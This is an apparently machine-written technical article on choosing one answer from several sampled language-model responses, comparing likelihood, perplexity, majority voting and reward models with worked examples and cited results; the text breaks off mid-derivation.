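# Can Likelihood and Perplexity Pick the Correct Solution? A Comparison with Majority Voting and Reward Models

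## Choosing one answer from several samples

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. On a hard mathematics problem, some tries may reach the right answer while others go wrong. Developers can therefore have the model answer several times and return only one of the answers. This raises accuracy without further training, as long as the method of choosing does better than picking at random.

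For some tasks, a tool can check each answer, as a proof checker does for formal proofs and unit tests do for programs. Most questions have no such tool. The method that then needs the least computation is to keep the answer with the highest probability, using the token probabilities the model already computed. Whether more probable answers are also correct has to be tested by experiment. The two standard alternatives are majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and reward models, which are trained separately to grade answers.

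Each sampled response to a question is a candidate. It consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its answer, and usually a final answer.

### The probability of a text

At each position in a text, the network computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To sample a response, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Before applying the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution and makes the responses more varied, and lowering it does the opposite.

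The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule of probability, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain. For a question x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products are tiny for any text of ordinary length, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the sequence log-likelihood. Every term is zero or negative. A token with probability 0.8 adds about −0.22 and one with probability 0.01 adds about −4.6, so one very unlikely token lowers the sum about as much as twenty fairly likely ones.

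The mean log-probability is the sequence log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of minus that mean. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of one, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one half. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, point out that mean log-probability and perplexity are equivalent for selection, since the candidate with the highest mean always has the lowest perplexity. The sequence log-likelihood and the mean can favor different candidates when the candidates differ in length. All of these are confidence scores, which are numbers computed from a model's token probabilities and used to rank candidates.

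### Rules for choosing

Best-of-N selection samples N candidates, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. The score can be a confidence score or a grade from another model.

Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, needs no score. It extracts each candidate's final answer and returns the most common one, even if that answer has less than half the votes. The intuition, according to Xiao and Zhu, is that many different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) excludes candidates without a readable answer and breaks ties at random. Under this rule, voting over two valid answers has no systematic advantage over taking a single one, so voting needs at least three to help. It also needs answers that a program can compare, so it is poorly suited to essays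 and most computer code. Weighted voting counts each candidate's vote in proportion to a score or rank.

A reward model is a separately trained model that reads a question and a candidate solution and outputs a score. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole, and its training data need only record whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores every step, so its training data need a label for every step, which takes far more labour. Xiao and Zhu give the example of solving 2x + 4 = 10. A model might write that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then that 5 − 2 = 3, and conclude that x = 3. An outcome reward model may give this solution a high score because the answer is right, even though the reasoning is nonsense, whereas a good process reward model gives the first step a low score. Developers combine the step scores into one number, usually by taking the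 lowest or the average. With step scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the lowest is 0.1 and the average is 0.63, so the choice of method can change which candidate is selected.

A useful selector must beat single-sample accuracy, the average accuracy of one randomly chosen candidate. Otherwise, the computation spent on the other samples is wasted. No selector can exceed oracle accuracy, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, because it cannot return a correct answer that is missing from the set.

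If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls this coverage. A model that solves a question one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The formula applies to each question separately, and averaging p over a benchmark first gives the wrong result. For example, if one question has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.1, five samples of each give an average coverage of about 70%, whereas applying the formula to the average p of 0.5 gives 97%.

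Researchers draw a fixed pool of n samples for each question, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all subsets of size k that contain at least one correct sample. If 2 of 64 samples are correct, for example, about 24% of subsets of size 8 contain at least one of them.

Methods for selecting an answer can fall far short of oracle accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that oracle accuracy came close to 100% as the number of samples grew. Majority voting, best-of-N selection with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores all levelled off well below that, before 100 samples. Plain voting levels off because a correct answer that turns up rarely does not change which answer is the most common.

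### One question, five candidates

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" five times. The correct answer is 408. The token counts and mean log-probabilities in this table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Candidate | Final answer | Tokens | Mean log-probability | Sequence log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 100 | −0.20 | −20.0 | 1.22 |
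| B | 408 | 90 | −0.22 | −19.8 | 1.25 |
| C | 398 | 40 | −0.30 | −12.0 | 1.35 |
| D | none (repetitive text) | 300 | −0.05 | −15.0 | 1.05 |
| E | 408 | 120 | −0.25 | −30.0 | 1.28 |

C is wrong but has the highest sequence log-likelihood, −12. Its tokens are the least probable on average, but it has only 40, and each further token can only lower the sum. C's exact text is about 3,000 times as probable as A's.

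Perplexity removes this advantage of short texts but favours repetitive ones, because after a phrase has occurred several times, the model gives a high probability to its occurring again. D has the lowest perplexity, 1.05, although it contains no answer. Kang and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on problems from the MATH benchmark, and found that perplexity disproportionately favoured responses without an answer. They attributed such responses to self-repetition, early stopping and overlong reasoning that ignored the instructions.

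The vote gives 408 three votes and 398 one, with D abstaining, so majority voting returns the correct answer.

If a program first discards D because it has no answer, then A has the lowest perplexity, and A is correct. C still has the highest sequence log-likelihood. Kang and colleagues applied a similar filter before they compared confidence scores on a mathematics benchmark. The filter raises accuracy by itself. A random choice is right 60% of the time among all five candidates and 75% of the time among the four with an answer, so this 15-point gain should not be credited to perplexity. Kang and colleagues therefore included a baseline that returns the first response with an extractable answer. Unless a confidence score beats this baseline, there is no evidence that it adds information beyond the filter.

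In this example, once D is removed, all three correct candidates have a lower perplexity than C, so perplexity ranks the remaining candidates perfectly. But a single invented question shows only that this can happen. It is harder than it looks to establish how often it happens with real models, because the most common test of a confidence score doesn't measure that.

### Telling questions apart and ranking candidates

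The usual test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that always rank correct answers above incorrect ones give 1.

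How well the AUROC reflects selection depends largely on whether it compares answers to the same question. A selector chooses only among candidates for a single question, but researchers often pool the candidates for all questions before computing the AUROC, and most pairs then contain candidates for different questions.

A small example, adapted from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, shows how far apart the two tests can be. A model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, and every candidate has a mean log-probability of −0.1. It answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once, and every candidate has a mean log-probability of −0.4. There are ten correct and ten incorrect candidates in total, which makes 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate:

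- In 81 pairs the correct candidate belongs to the easy question and the incorrect one to the hard question. The correct one has the higher score in all of them.
- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the incorrect candidate has the higher score.
- In 18 pairs both candidates belong to the same question. All 18 are ties and count as 9.

The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within each question it is 0.5, the value for random scores. Best-of-N selection with this score would have to break a ten-way tie at random on each question, so it would be right 90% of the time on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. Its average accuracy of 50% equals the single-sample accuracy, while the oracle accuracy is 100%.

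The same holds for any score that depends on the question alone, however well it predicts success. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows, in theory and in experiments on models that reason in hidden states instead of text, that predicting which problems a model will solve need not help to rank the candidate answers to one problem. Such predictions can still help decide how many samples each question should get. Zhou and colleagues did this with a confidence score from the first 1,000 tokens of each response. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82% compared with a fixed 256 samples per question, and accuracy fell by no more than about a third of a percentage point. They still needed a separate method to choose the answer.

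Real confidence scores lie somewhere between this extreme case and a perfect ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores on 660,480 responses from five recent reasoning models to competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). One score, the maximum log-probability, averages the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. It is similar to the mean log-probability, which uses the token that the model actually sampled. The maximum log-probability had a pooled AUROC of 0.697, but for pairs of responses to the same question its AUROC was 0.507, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The score with the highest pooled AUROC, the gap in log-probability between the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, reached 0.799 pooled and 0.583 within questions.

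The pooled figure can hide this weakness because about 99% of the pairs in the data came from different questions. The problem gets worse on larger benchmarks, because the number of such pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of questions, while the number of same-question pairs grows only in proportion to it. Averages over models also hide differences between models. Within questions, the maximum log-probability scored 0.624 for Gemma 4-E4B but only 0.416 for the larger Gemma 4-26B, where the wrong response got the higher value more often than the right one.

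The contrast may be partly an artefact for the gap score, but it holds for the maximum log-probability. Pooled data include questions that the model always or never gets right, and no selector can make a difference on those. Zhou and colleagues dropped these questions and measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher accuracy also had the higher average score. For the gap score, this fell from 74.0% to 66.6%, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.615 (here with equal weight for every question), and the remaining difference was within the margin of error. For the maximum log-probability, the figure without these questions was 60.6%, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.528.

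Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, faced a similar problem when looking for scores to use in weighted voting. The standard way to judge such scores was by calibration. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. But a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. For example, it could assign 0.95 to every answer on questions the model gets right 95% of the time, and 0.05 to every answer on questions it gets right 5% of the time.

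Their results, averaged over nine models and four benchmarks, support this. The best-calibrated score came from asking the model to rate its own response as 0 or 1. It ranked the correct response higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs, and plain voting needed just 11 samples to match weighted voting with ten. The length-normalised probability of the response, which is one divided by its perplexity, had the worst calibration error of the four scores they tested. But it ranked 59.0% of same-question pairs correctly, and plain voting needed between 14 and 15 samples to match voting with ten samples weighted by this score. That 59.0% is clearly better than the 50.7% Zhou and colleagues found for the maximum log-probability, but the two scores are defined slightly differently, and the earlier study used older models and mostly easier questions.

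Even a score that only modestly favors correct candidates would be useful. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that if a model gives the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, majority voting needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If every correct answer carried twice the weight of an incorrect one, fewer than ten samples would be enough. No real score is that reliable, but the calculation gives an idea of how much it could help to rank candidates within a question.

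Scores from language model judges have the same problem as confidence scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge that graded responses from 0 to 100, on 5,000 prompts with four candidates each. The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts. Selecting the response with the highest grade achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. This was partly because most of the variation in grades was between prompts, and partly because the judge used only about 20 different grades, so two thirds of the comparisons within a prompt were ties. Token probabilities rarely tie, but they also vary mostly between prompts.

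Accuracy after selection depends on the rule that uses the score as well as on the score itself, so it too is an imperfect test of the score. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five candidates. Four share the same wrong answer and have a score of 1 each, while the correct one has a score of 2. The scores rank the candidates perfectly, so best-of-N selection returns the correct answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and returns the wrong one, by 4 to 2.

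## Picking the most likely or least perplexing sample

The simplest selector built on token probabilities is best-of-N selection with the model's own likelihood as the score. It takes three steps:

1. Sample N candidates, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Score each one by its sequence log-likelihood ("the sum" for short) or, to rank by perplexity, by its mean log-probability ("the mean").
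3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

In the second step, a program can record log-probabilities before or after dividing the logits by the temperature. The two versions can rank the same candidates differently because the temperature changes some distributions more than others.

Ranking samples by the sum of their token log-probabilities is a rough search for the most probable response. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) shows that finding that response exactly is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, so sampling several responses and scoring them is a practical substitute.

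Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, but it may not find the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of A has probability 0.5 and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9, greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability at most 0.30, while the best response starting with B has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding is still a useful baseline because it needs only one response, and a selector that needs 50 samples should do better.

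### Early uses in chatbots and code

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) called this method sample-and-rank in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* and used it for Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the most probable one. The usual alternative was beam search, which extends several partial replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search found replies with far higher scores, but they were dull. When the researchers asked Meena why it liked the ocean, the top ten beam-search replies were all variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it" or "Why don't you like the ocean?" The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the beach and a degree in marine biology.

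Human raters judged whether Meena's replies made sense and whether they were specific. The average of the two rates was about 10 points higher with 20 samples than with one. But with 400 samples, the replies made sense less often than with 20. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) later compared sample-and-rank with beam search and other decoding methods.

Programs, unlike chatbot replies, can be tested for correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with unit tests. They also compared ways to choose one program when no tests are available, as in an autocomplete tool that shows a single suggestion. Choosing the program with the highest mean token log-probability did better than choosing at random, but choosing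 by the sum could do slightly worse.

The best model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, the program with the highest mean log-probability was correct for 44.5% of problems, and at least one program was correct for 77.5%. Selecting by mean log-probability therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between a single sample and an oracle that picks a correct program whenever there is one.

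The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Codex-S did best on a single try at temperature 0, but a large pool needs a higher temperature to contain different programs. At temperature 0.8, a single sample solved only 32.2% of the problems. Choosing by mean log-probability therefore gained about 12 points over a random sample from the pool, but nearly half of that gain only made up for the accuracy lost by raising the temperature.

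Chen and colleagues also trained a second model to write descriptions of programs, and chose the program from which this model was most likely to produce the original problem description. This more elaborate score beat random choice but did worse than the mean.

The mean became a common baseline for code, although its performance varied. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) measured rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct program always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On HumanEval, with a later version of Codex, the mean scored 0.604, while a simple alternative, ranking programs by their similarity to the rest of the pool, scored 0.515. For another combination of model and benchmark, the mean scored 0.29 and the alternative 0.435.

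### How length affects the sum

An extra token can never raise the sum of log-probabilities, so a short program that skips a special case can outrank a longer one that handles it. This may explain why ranking by the sum did so poorly in the Codex experiments.

On reasoning tasks, the sum has done better. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, using seven models and six tasks that included school mathematics, logic puzzles and university science questions. Selecting by the sum beat picking a response at random for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding on at least one task for each model, but not for every combination. In most cases, accuracy stopped rising at about 10 or 20 samples.

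Huang and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Some models, such as the small Llama-3.2-3B, were too weak on a task for their probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases, the responses chosen by the sum were too short to contain the necessary reasoning. This happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where writing out the steps helps a model reach the answer. The mean and majority voting generally gave larger gains than the sum.

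That result comes from models that wrote at most 512 tokens per response. Reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, often write thousands, and for them a preference for short traces can be an advantage. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies have found longer traces less likely to be correct. It therefore weights votes by length, and achieves higher accuracy than plain voting or voting weighted by confidence scores.

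In *PiCSAR*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 5,651 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition problems, while wrong ones averaged 15,761. Responses of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for those over 10,000 tokens.

Length differences this large can easily determine the ranking. If a 5,651-token trace and a 15,761-token trace both have a mean log-probability of −0.1 per token, their sums are about −565 and −1,576. The longer trace would rank higher only if its mean were above −0.036, almost three times closer to zero.

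But these length figures pool all questions, and harder questions tend to lead to both longer traces and more errors, so the figures probably overstate how well length separates the candidates for a single question. It is also unclear how much the sum improves on length alone. Returning the shortest candidate with an answer would be a useful control. If that did as well as the sum, the token probabilities would be contributing little.

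### How length affects the mean

The mean does not automatically penalize length, but it depends on a text's layout because some layouts have more predictable tokens.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that choosing training examples by average log-probability favors traces with longer reasoning steps. The first token of a step tends to have a low probability, because a new step can begin in many ways, while later tokens are easier to predict. Suppose the first token of each step has a log-probability of −2 and every other token has −0.1. A trace with 10-token steps then has a mean of −0.29, and one with 40-token steps has a mean of about −0.15. The second trace would be chosen even if both had the same total length and quality of reasoning.

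Repetition has a stronger effect. Suppose a response has 200 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.3, and the model then falls into a loop and repeats a phrase for another 600 tokens at −0.01 each. The mean rises from −0.3 to −0.08, so the perplexity falls from 1.35 to 1.09, although the loop added nothing. The summed log-probability penalizes the loop, but only by falling from −60 to −66. The sum is therefore an unreliable way to remove repetitive text, especially if the loop starts early and the response contains few other tokens.

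Such loops occur in practice. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports looping and incoherent outputs with surprisingly low perplexity.

Kang and colleagues measured the length bias directly on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems released after the model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 64 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6. Longer responses tended to have lower perplexity, so selection by perplexity favoured them. The researchers tried selecting from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses, and accuracy with perplexity stopped improving or fell after 16. Of the scores they tested, only self-certainty kept improving accuracy up to 64 responses. Self-certainty uses the full next-token distribution and showed no clear preference for long responses.

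Kang and colleagues removed responses without an answer before selection, so those responses cannot explain the result on LiveBench-Math. Some of the problem must come from how perplexity ranks responses that do contain an answer.

Without that filter, the ranking gets worse. Kang and colleagues found the preference for responses without an answer on MATH's Level 4 problems, the second hardest of five levels. The perplexities of correct and incorrect responses also overlapped heavily there. On the easiest level, fewer than 2% of responses lacked an answer, so they attribute the failures mainly to the model's limited ability. This makes the flaw more serious for selection, because a good selector could help most on hard questions.

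### From 6 to 32 samples

Leang and colleagues compare the sum and the mean most directly. Their method adds the probability of the final answer to that of the reasoning trace, but they also tested the trace alone, scored by the sum or the mean. For the smaller models, they sampled 6 or 32 candidates per question at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged three runs. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

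| Model and selector | MATH500, 6 samples | MATH500, 32 samples | GPQA-Diamond, 6 samples | GPQA-Diamond, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sum | 53.07 | 51.53 | 29.12 | 32.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean | 50.67 | 47.13 | 22.05 | 18.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | 72.80 | 82.20 | 65.82 | 92.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sum | 45.87 | 45.87 | 30.64 | 32.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mean | 46.33 | 46.47 | 29.80 | 27.95 |
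| Gemma-2-9B, oracle | 58.47 | 66.67 | 55.22 | 82.49 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, selecting by the mean became less accurate on both benchmarks as the pool grew, falling by 3.5 points on MATH500 and 3.7 on GPQA-Diamond. Both declines are more than twice their standard error, though they are based on only three runs. Oracle accuracy, the share of problems for which the pool contains a correct answer, rose by 9 points on MATH500 and 27 on GPQA-Diamond.

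The figures for GPQA-Diamond are especially low. Its questions have four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B was right 28% of the time. Selecting by the mean was less accurate than both with 6 samples and even less accurate with 32, possibly because it often selected responses without a usable answer, as perplexity did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

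The sum held up better but did not clearly improve. It fell 1.5 points on MATH500, which is about three standard errors. It rose 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, but this is within the noise because the three runs with 32 samples varied widely.

For Gemma-2-9B, the two scores were close on MATH500, and neither changed much with more samples. On GPQA-Diamond, the mean fell by about 2 points, which is also within the noise. The models probably differed because Gemma's responses varied less in length. Leang and colleagues ranked the candidates for each question by their combined score and counted the sentences in each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked candidates averaged 16 sentences and the lowest-ranked 65. For Gemma, the averages were 9 and 12. When candidates are about the same length, the sum and the mean rank them in nearly the same order, and neither has much length bias.

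Leang and colleagues ran the same test on three more models, using 16 samples instead of 32 for the two largest. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy with the mean fell for all five models as the pool grew. The largest drop was from 49.33% to 37.88%, for Qwen3-32B with only 16 samples. With the sum, accuracy rose for three models and fell for two. On MATH500, a larger pool didn't improve accuracy for any model with the sum, and improved it by at most 0.14 points with the mean. Extra samples therefore helped little, even with the better of the two scores.

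Leang and colleagues also found a large difference between the scores for reasoning models, which they tested with six samples. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B had a single-sample accuracy of 75.4%. Picking by the sum raised it to 80.0%, while picking by the mean lowered it to 67.8%. For a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, single-sample accuracy was 38.0%, compared with 44.4% for the sum and 33.3% for the mean. Across three models and two years of AIME problems, picking by the sum beat single-sample accuracy in all six cases, while picking by the mean did so in only two. Each year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points, but the pattern fits the finding that wrong traces tend to be much longer.

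This is the opposite of the result for Codex, where the mean helped and the sum did not. Length could explain the difference, since a very short program may be incomplete, whereas a very long reasoning trace is often a sign that the model is stuck. Neither score is better in general, so a developer would have to test both on their own model and task.

### Why more samples can lower accuracy

A larger pool can only raise oracle accuracy, but it can lower a selector's accuracy because it changes which part of the score's range the winner comes from. On average, the best-scoring of 6 candidates lies at about the 86th percentile of all the responses the model could have produced for that question, the best of 32 at the 97th, and the best of 400 at the 99.75th. More samples help the selector only if accuracy keeps rising toward the very top of the range.

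In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested whether text quality keeps rising with likelihood. They had crowdworkers rate text continuations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, across a wide range of log-likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. The most probable texts were mostly repetition. For example, after a passage about an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that copied the passage had −14.

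All the texts in this study had 30 tokens, so the sum and the mean of their token log-probabilities rank them identically, and correcting for length could not have avoided the trap. The study measured how readers rated ordinary prose, not whether answers were correct, and GPT-2 is far weaker than current models. But it shows that a score can be a good guide to quality over most of its range and a bad one at the top.

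The texts beyond the turning point had a total probability of less than 0.5%, so a single random sample will almost never be one of them. If their share is exactly 0.5%, a pool of 20 samples contains at least one about 10% of the time, a pool of 64 about 27% of the time and a pool of 400 about 87% of the time. Whenever the pool contains any of these texts, selection by likelihood returns one of them, because they all rank above every ordinary candidate. This would explain a pattern like Meena's, where selecting from 20 samples was better than taking one, but selecting from 400 gave responses that made less sense than selecting from 20. The share of such texts in Meena's output may have been different, though.

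Besides bad text, the top-scoring sample may be a fluent wrong answer or a correct-looking trace with unusually long steps. In a small pool, the top-scoring sample is often good simply because good candidates are common. As the pool grows, the choice depends more on whatever produces the most extreme scores, even if that has little to do with correctness. The same can happen with reward models, when the selected responses score highly because of the model's errors.

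There is also a theoretical reason to expect confident mistakes. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study compact Transformers, a mathematically restricted form of the neural network behind most language models. They prove that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, then there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but predicts incorrectly. The theorem does not establish how often such sequences occur among samples, so it cannot be used to predict the pool size at which accuracy will start to fall.

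Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid texts with suspiciously high likelihood by rejecting every text above the turning point and sampling from the rest in a way that favoured probable texts. The results were worse than those of ordinary methods that adjust the probabilities token by token. For best-of-N selection, a likelihood cutoff would also have to vary with the question and the length of the response, since a log-likelihood of −58 means something quite different for 30 tokens than for 3,000. A simpler approach is to remove repetitive candidates and those that give no answer before ranking, and to choose the pool size using questions with known answers instead of assuming that more samples are better.

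## Majority voting compared with likelihood

Majority voting doesn't use token probabilities directly, but it depends on them because the model samples each trace according to them. An answer's share of the votes estimates the total probability of all the traces that lead to it. Selection by likelihood compares individual traces and ignores how many of them reach the same answer.

### A vote as a sum over traces

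Write g(t) for the final answer of a trace t. The total probability of an answer a to a question x is

p(a | x) = Σ p(t | x), summed over every trace t with g(t) = a

There are far too many possible traces for a program to compute this sum, but it can estimate the sum by sampling. An answer with a total probability of 60% gets 12 of 20 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about two votes. The vote share estimates the answer's probability under the distribution the program samples from, so changing the temperature changes the probability being estimated.

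Suppose 6,000 different traces lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.01%, for a total of 60%. One stereotyped trace, with a probability of 5%, leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 35% is spread thinly over many other wrong answers, whose traces each have a probability below 0.01%. The right answer is then 12 times as probable as the stereotyped wrong one, but the most likely trace is wrong and is 500 times as probable as any correct trace.

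The table gives the accuracy of both methods on this question, assuming that none of the thinly spread wrong answers appears twice and that ties break at random.

| Samples | Highest likelihood | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 81% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 92% |
| 20 | 36% | over 99% |
| 64 | 4% | over 99% |

With three samples, likelihood does better than voting because the stereotyped trace is usually absent and the correct traces outrank the other wrong ones. With 20 samples, the stereotyped trace appears in 64% of pools, and likelihood selects it whenever it is present. Performance also rose and then fell as pools grew in the experiments on likelihood alone.

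Perplexity would give the same result if the traces had similar lengths. The log-likelihoods are about −3.0 for the stereotyped trace and −9.2 for each correct one, so the correct traces would need to be more than three times as long to have lower perplexity. Real reasoning traces are much less probable than these, and the wrong answer would more likely come from a family of short, formulaic traces than from just one, but the effect would be similar.

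### Shared errors and answers that cannot be counted

As the number of samples grows, majority voting converges on the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. For example, if each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over 100 samples is right only about 1% of the time.

Likelihood can succeed in such a case. Suppose a model produces only three traces: a correct one with 40% probability, and two with 30% each that reach the same wrong answer. Majority voting would favor the wrong answer by 60 to 40, but the most likely trace is correct.

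Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting for language models that predated reasoning models and wrote out their steps because the prompt showed them examples. They hypothesized that mistakes scatter over different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic slips, which can produce almost any number, but less so for questions that contain a trap, since many samples may make the same mistake.

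Voting also fails when no two answers match. If a model writes 20 different essays, each gets one vote, so voting is no better than choosing at random. Likelihood can still rank the essays, though not necessarily well. Wang, Wei and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but noted that it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two responses agree.

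Such a measure exists for programs. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, had the model write 100 test inputs for each programming problem and counted two programs as the same answer if they behaved identically on all of them. This method doesn't need to know the correct outputs, but it does require running untrusted code, and programs that share a bug will count as votes for the same wrong answer.

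### The 2022 experiments

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared voting with several uses of the model's probabilities. Their largest model was Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and they sampled 40 responses per question. They used both the probability of the whole response and the per-token probability, which is one divided by the perplexity. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy |
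|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one response | 56.5% |
| Majority voting | 74.4% |
| Total weight per answer, per-token probability | 74.1% |
| Total weight per answer, whole-response probability | 59.9% |
| Average weight per answer, per-token probability | 22.1% |
| Average weight per answer, whole-response probability | 56.3% |

Weighting votes by per-token probability made almost no difference, because the weights were nearly equal. In the earlier multiplication example, a perplexity of 1.22 gives a weight of 0.82 and a perplexity of 1.35 gives 0.74, so two votes for one answer easily outweigh one vote for another. Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded that the model assigned about the same likelihood to each of its responses and was poor at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

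Whole-response probabilities, by contrast, can differ so much that one response outweighs all the others combined. For example, two responses with log-likelihoods of −20 and −30 differ in probability by a factor of about 22,000. The 59.9% result is therefore probably close to what selecting the single likeliest response would have achieved.

The averages divide each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which removes the effect of agreement. An answer that appears in only one response can then beat an answer with 30 votes if that response has a high probability. Accuracy with per-token probabilities fell to 22.1%, far below that of a single greedy response, so nearly all the benefit of the weighted total came from counting votes.

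They also tested sample-and-rank directly on an early version of Codex. Ranking by log-probability improved accuracy as the number of samples grew, but by much less than voting over the same number. Voting over 40 samples raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 14.6% to 23.4%.

Using more beams in beam search could lower accuracy. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, the accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 19.7% with one sample to 25.3% with ten, though the standard deviations were about two points.

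These models are several generations old, and later confidence scores separate candidates better. Researchers have since weighted each candidate's vote by its rank on such a score, or removed low-scoring candidates before voting. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) uses the summed log-probability only to break ties.

### Estimation error and model error

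Zhou, Tan and colleagues offer a theory of why the two methods behave differently. They treat each as a way to estimate confidence, a number that should be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and measure the expected squared distance from that target. Write I for the target, p for the answer's total probability and n for the number of samples. For voting,

error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − I)²

The first term, the estimation error, is the variance of the vote share, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second, the model error, would remain even with infinitely many samples, because the model does not give the right answer a probability of 1. If that probability is 0.6, the model error is 0.16, and the estimation error is 0.024 with 10 samples and 0.0024 with 100.

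For likelihood, they consider a single trace with probability q. If the trace is in the pool, the program knows q exactly, and otherwise the estimate is 0. The chance that all n samples miss the trace is (1 − q)ⁿ, which leads to

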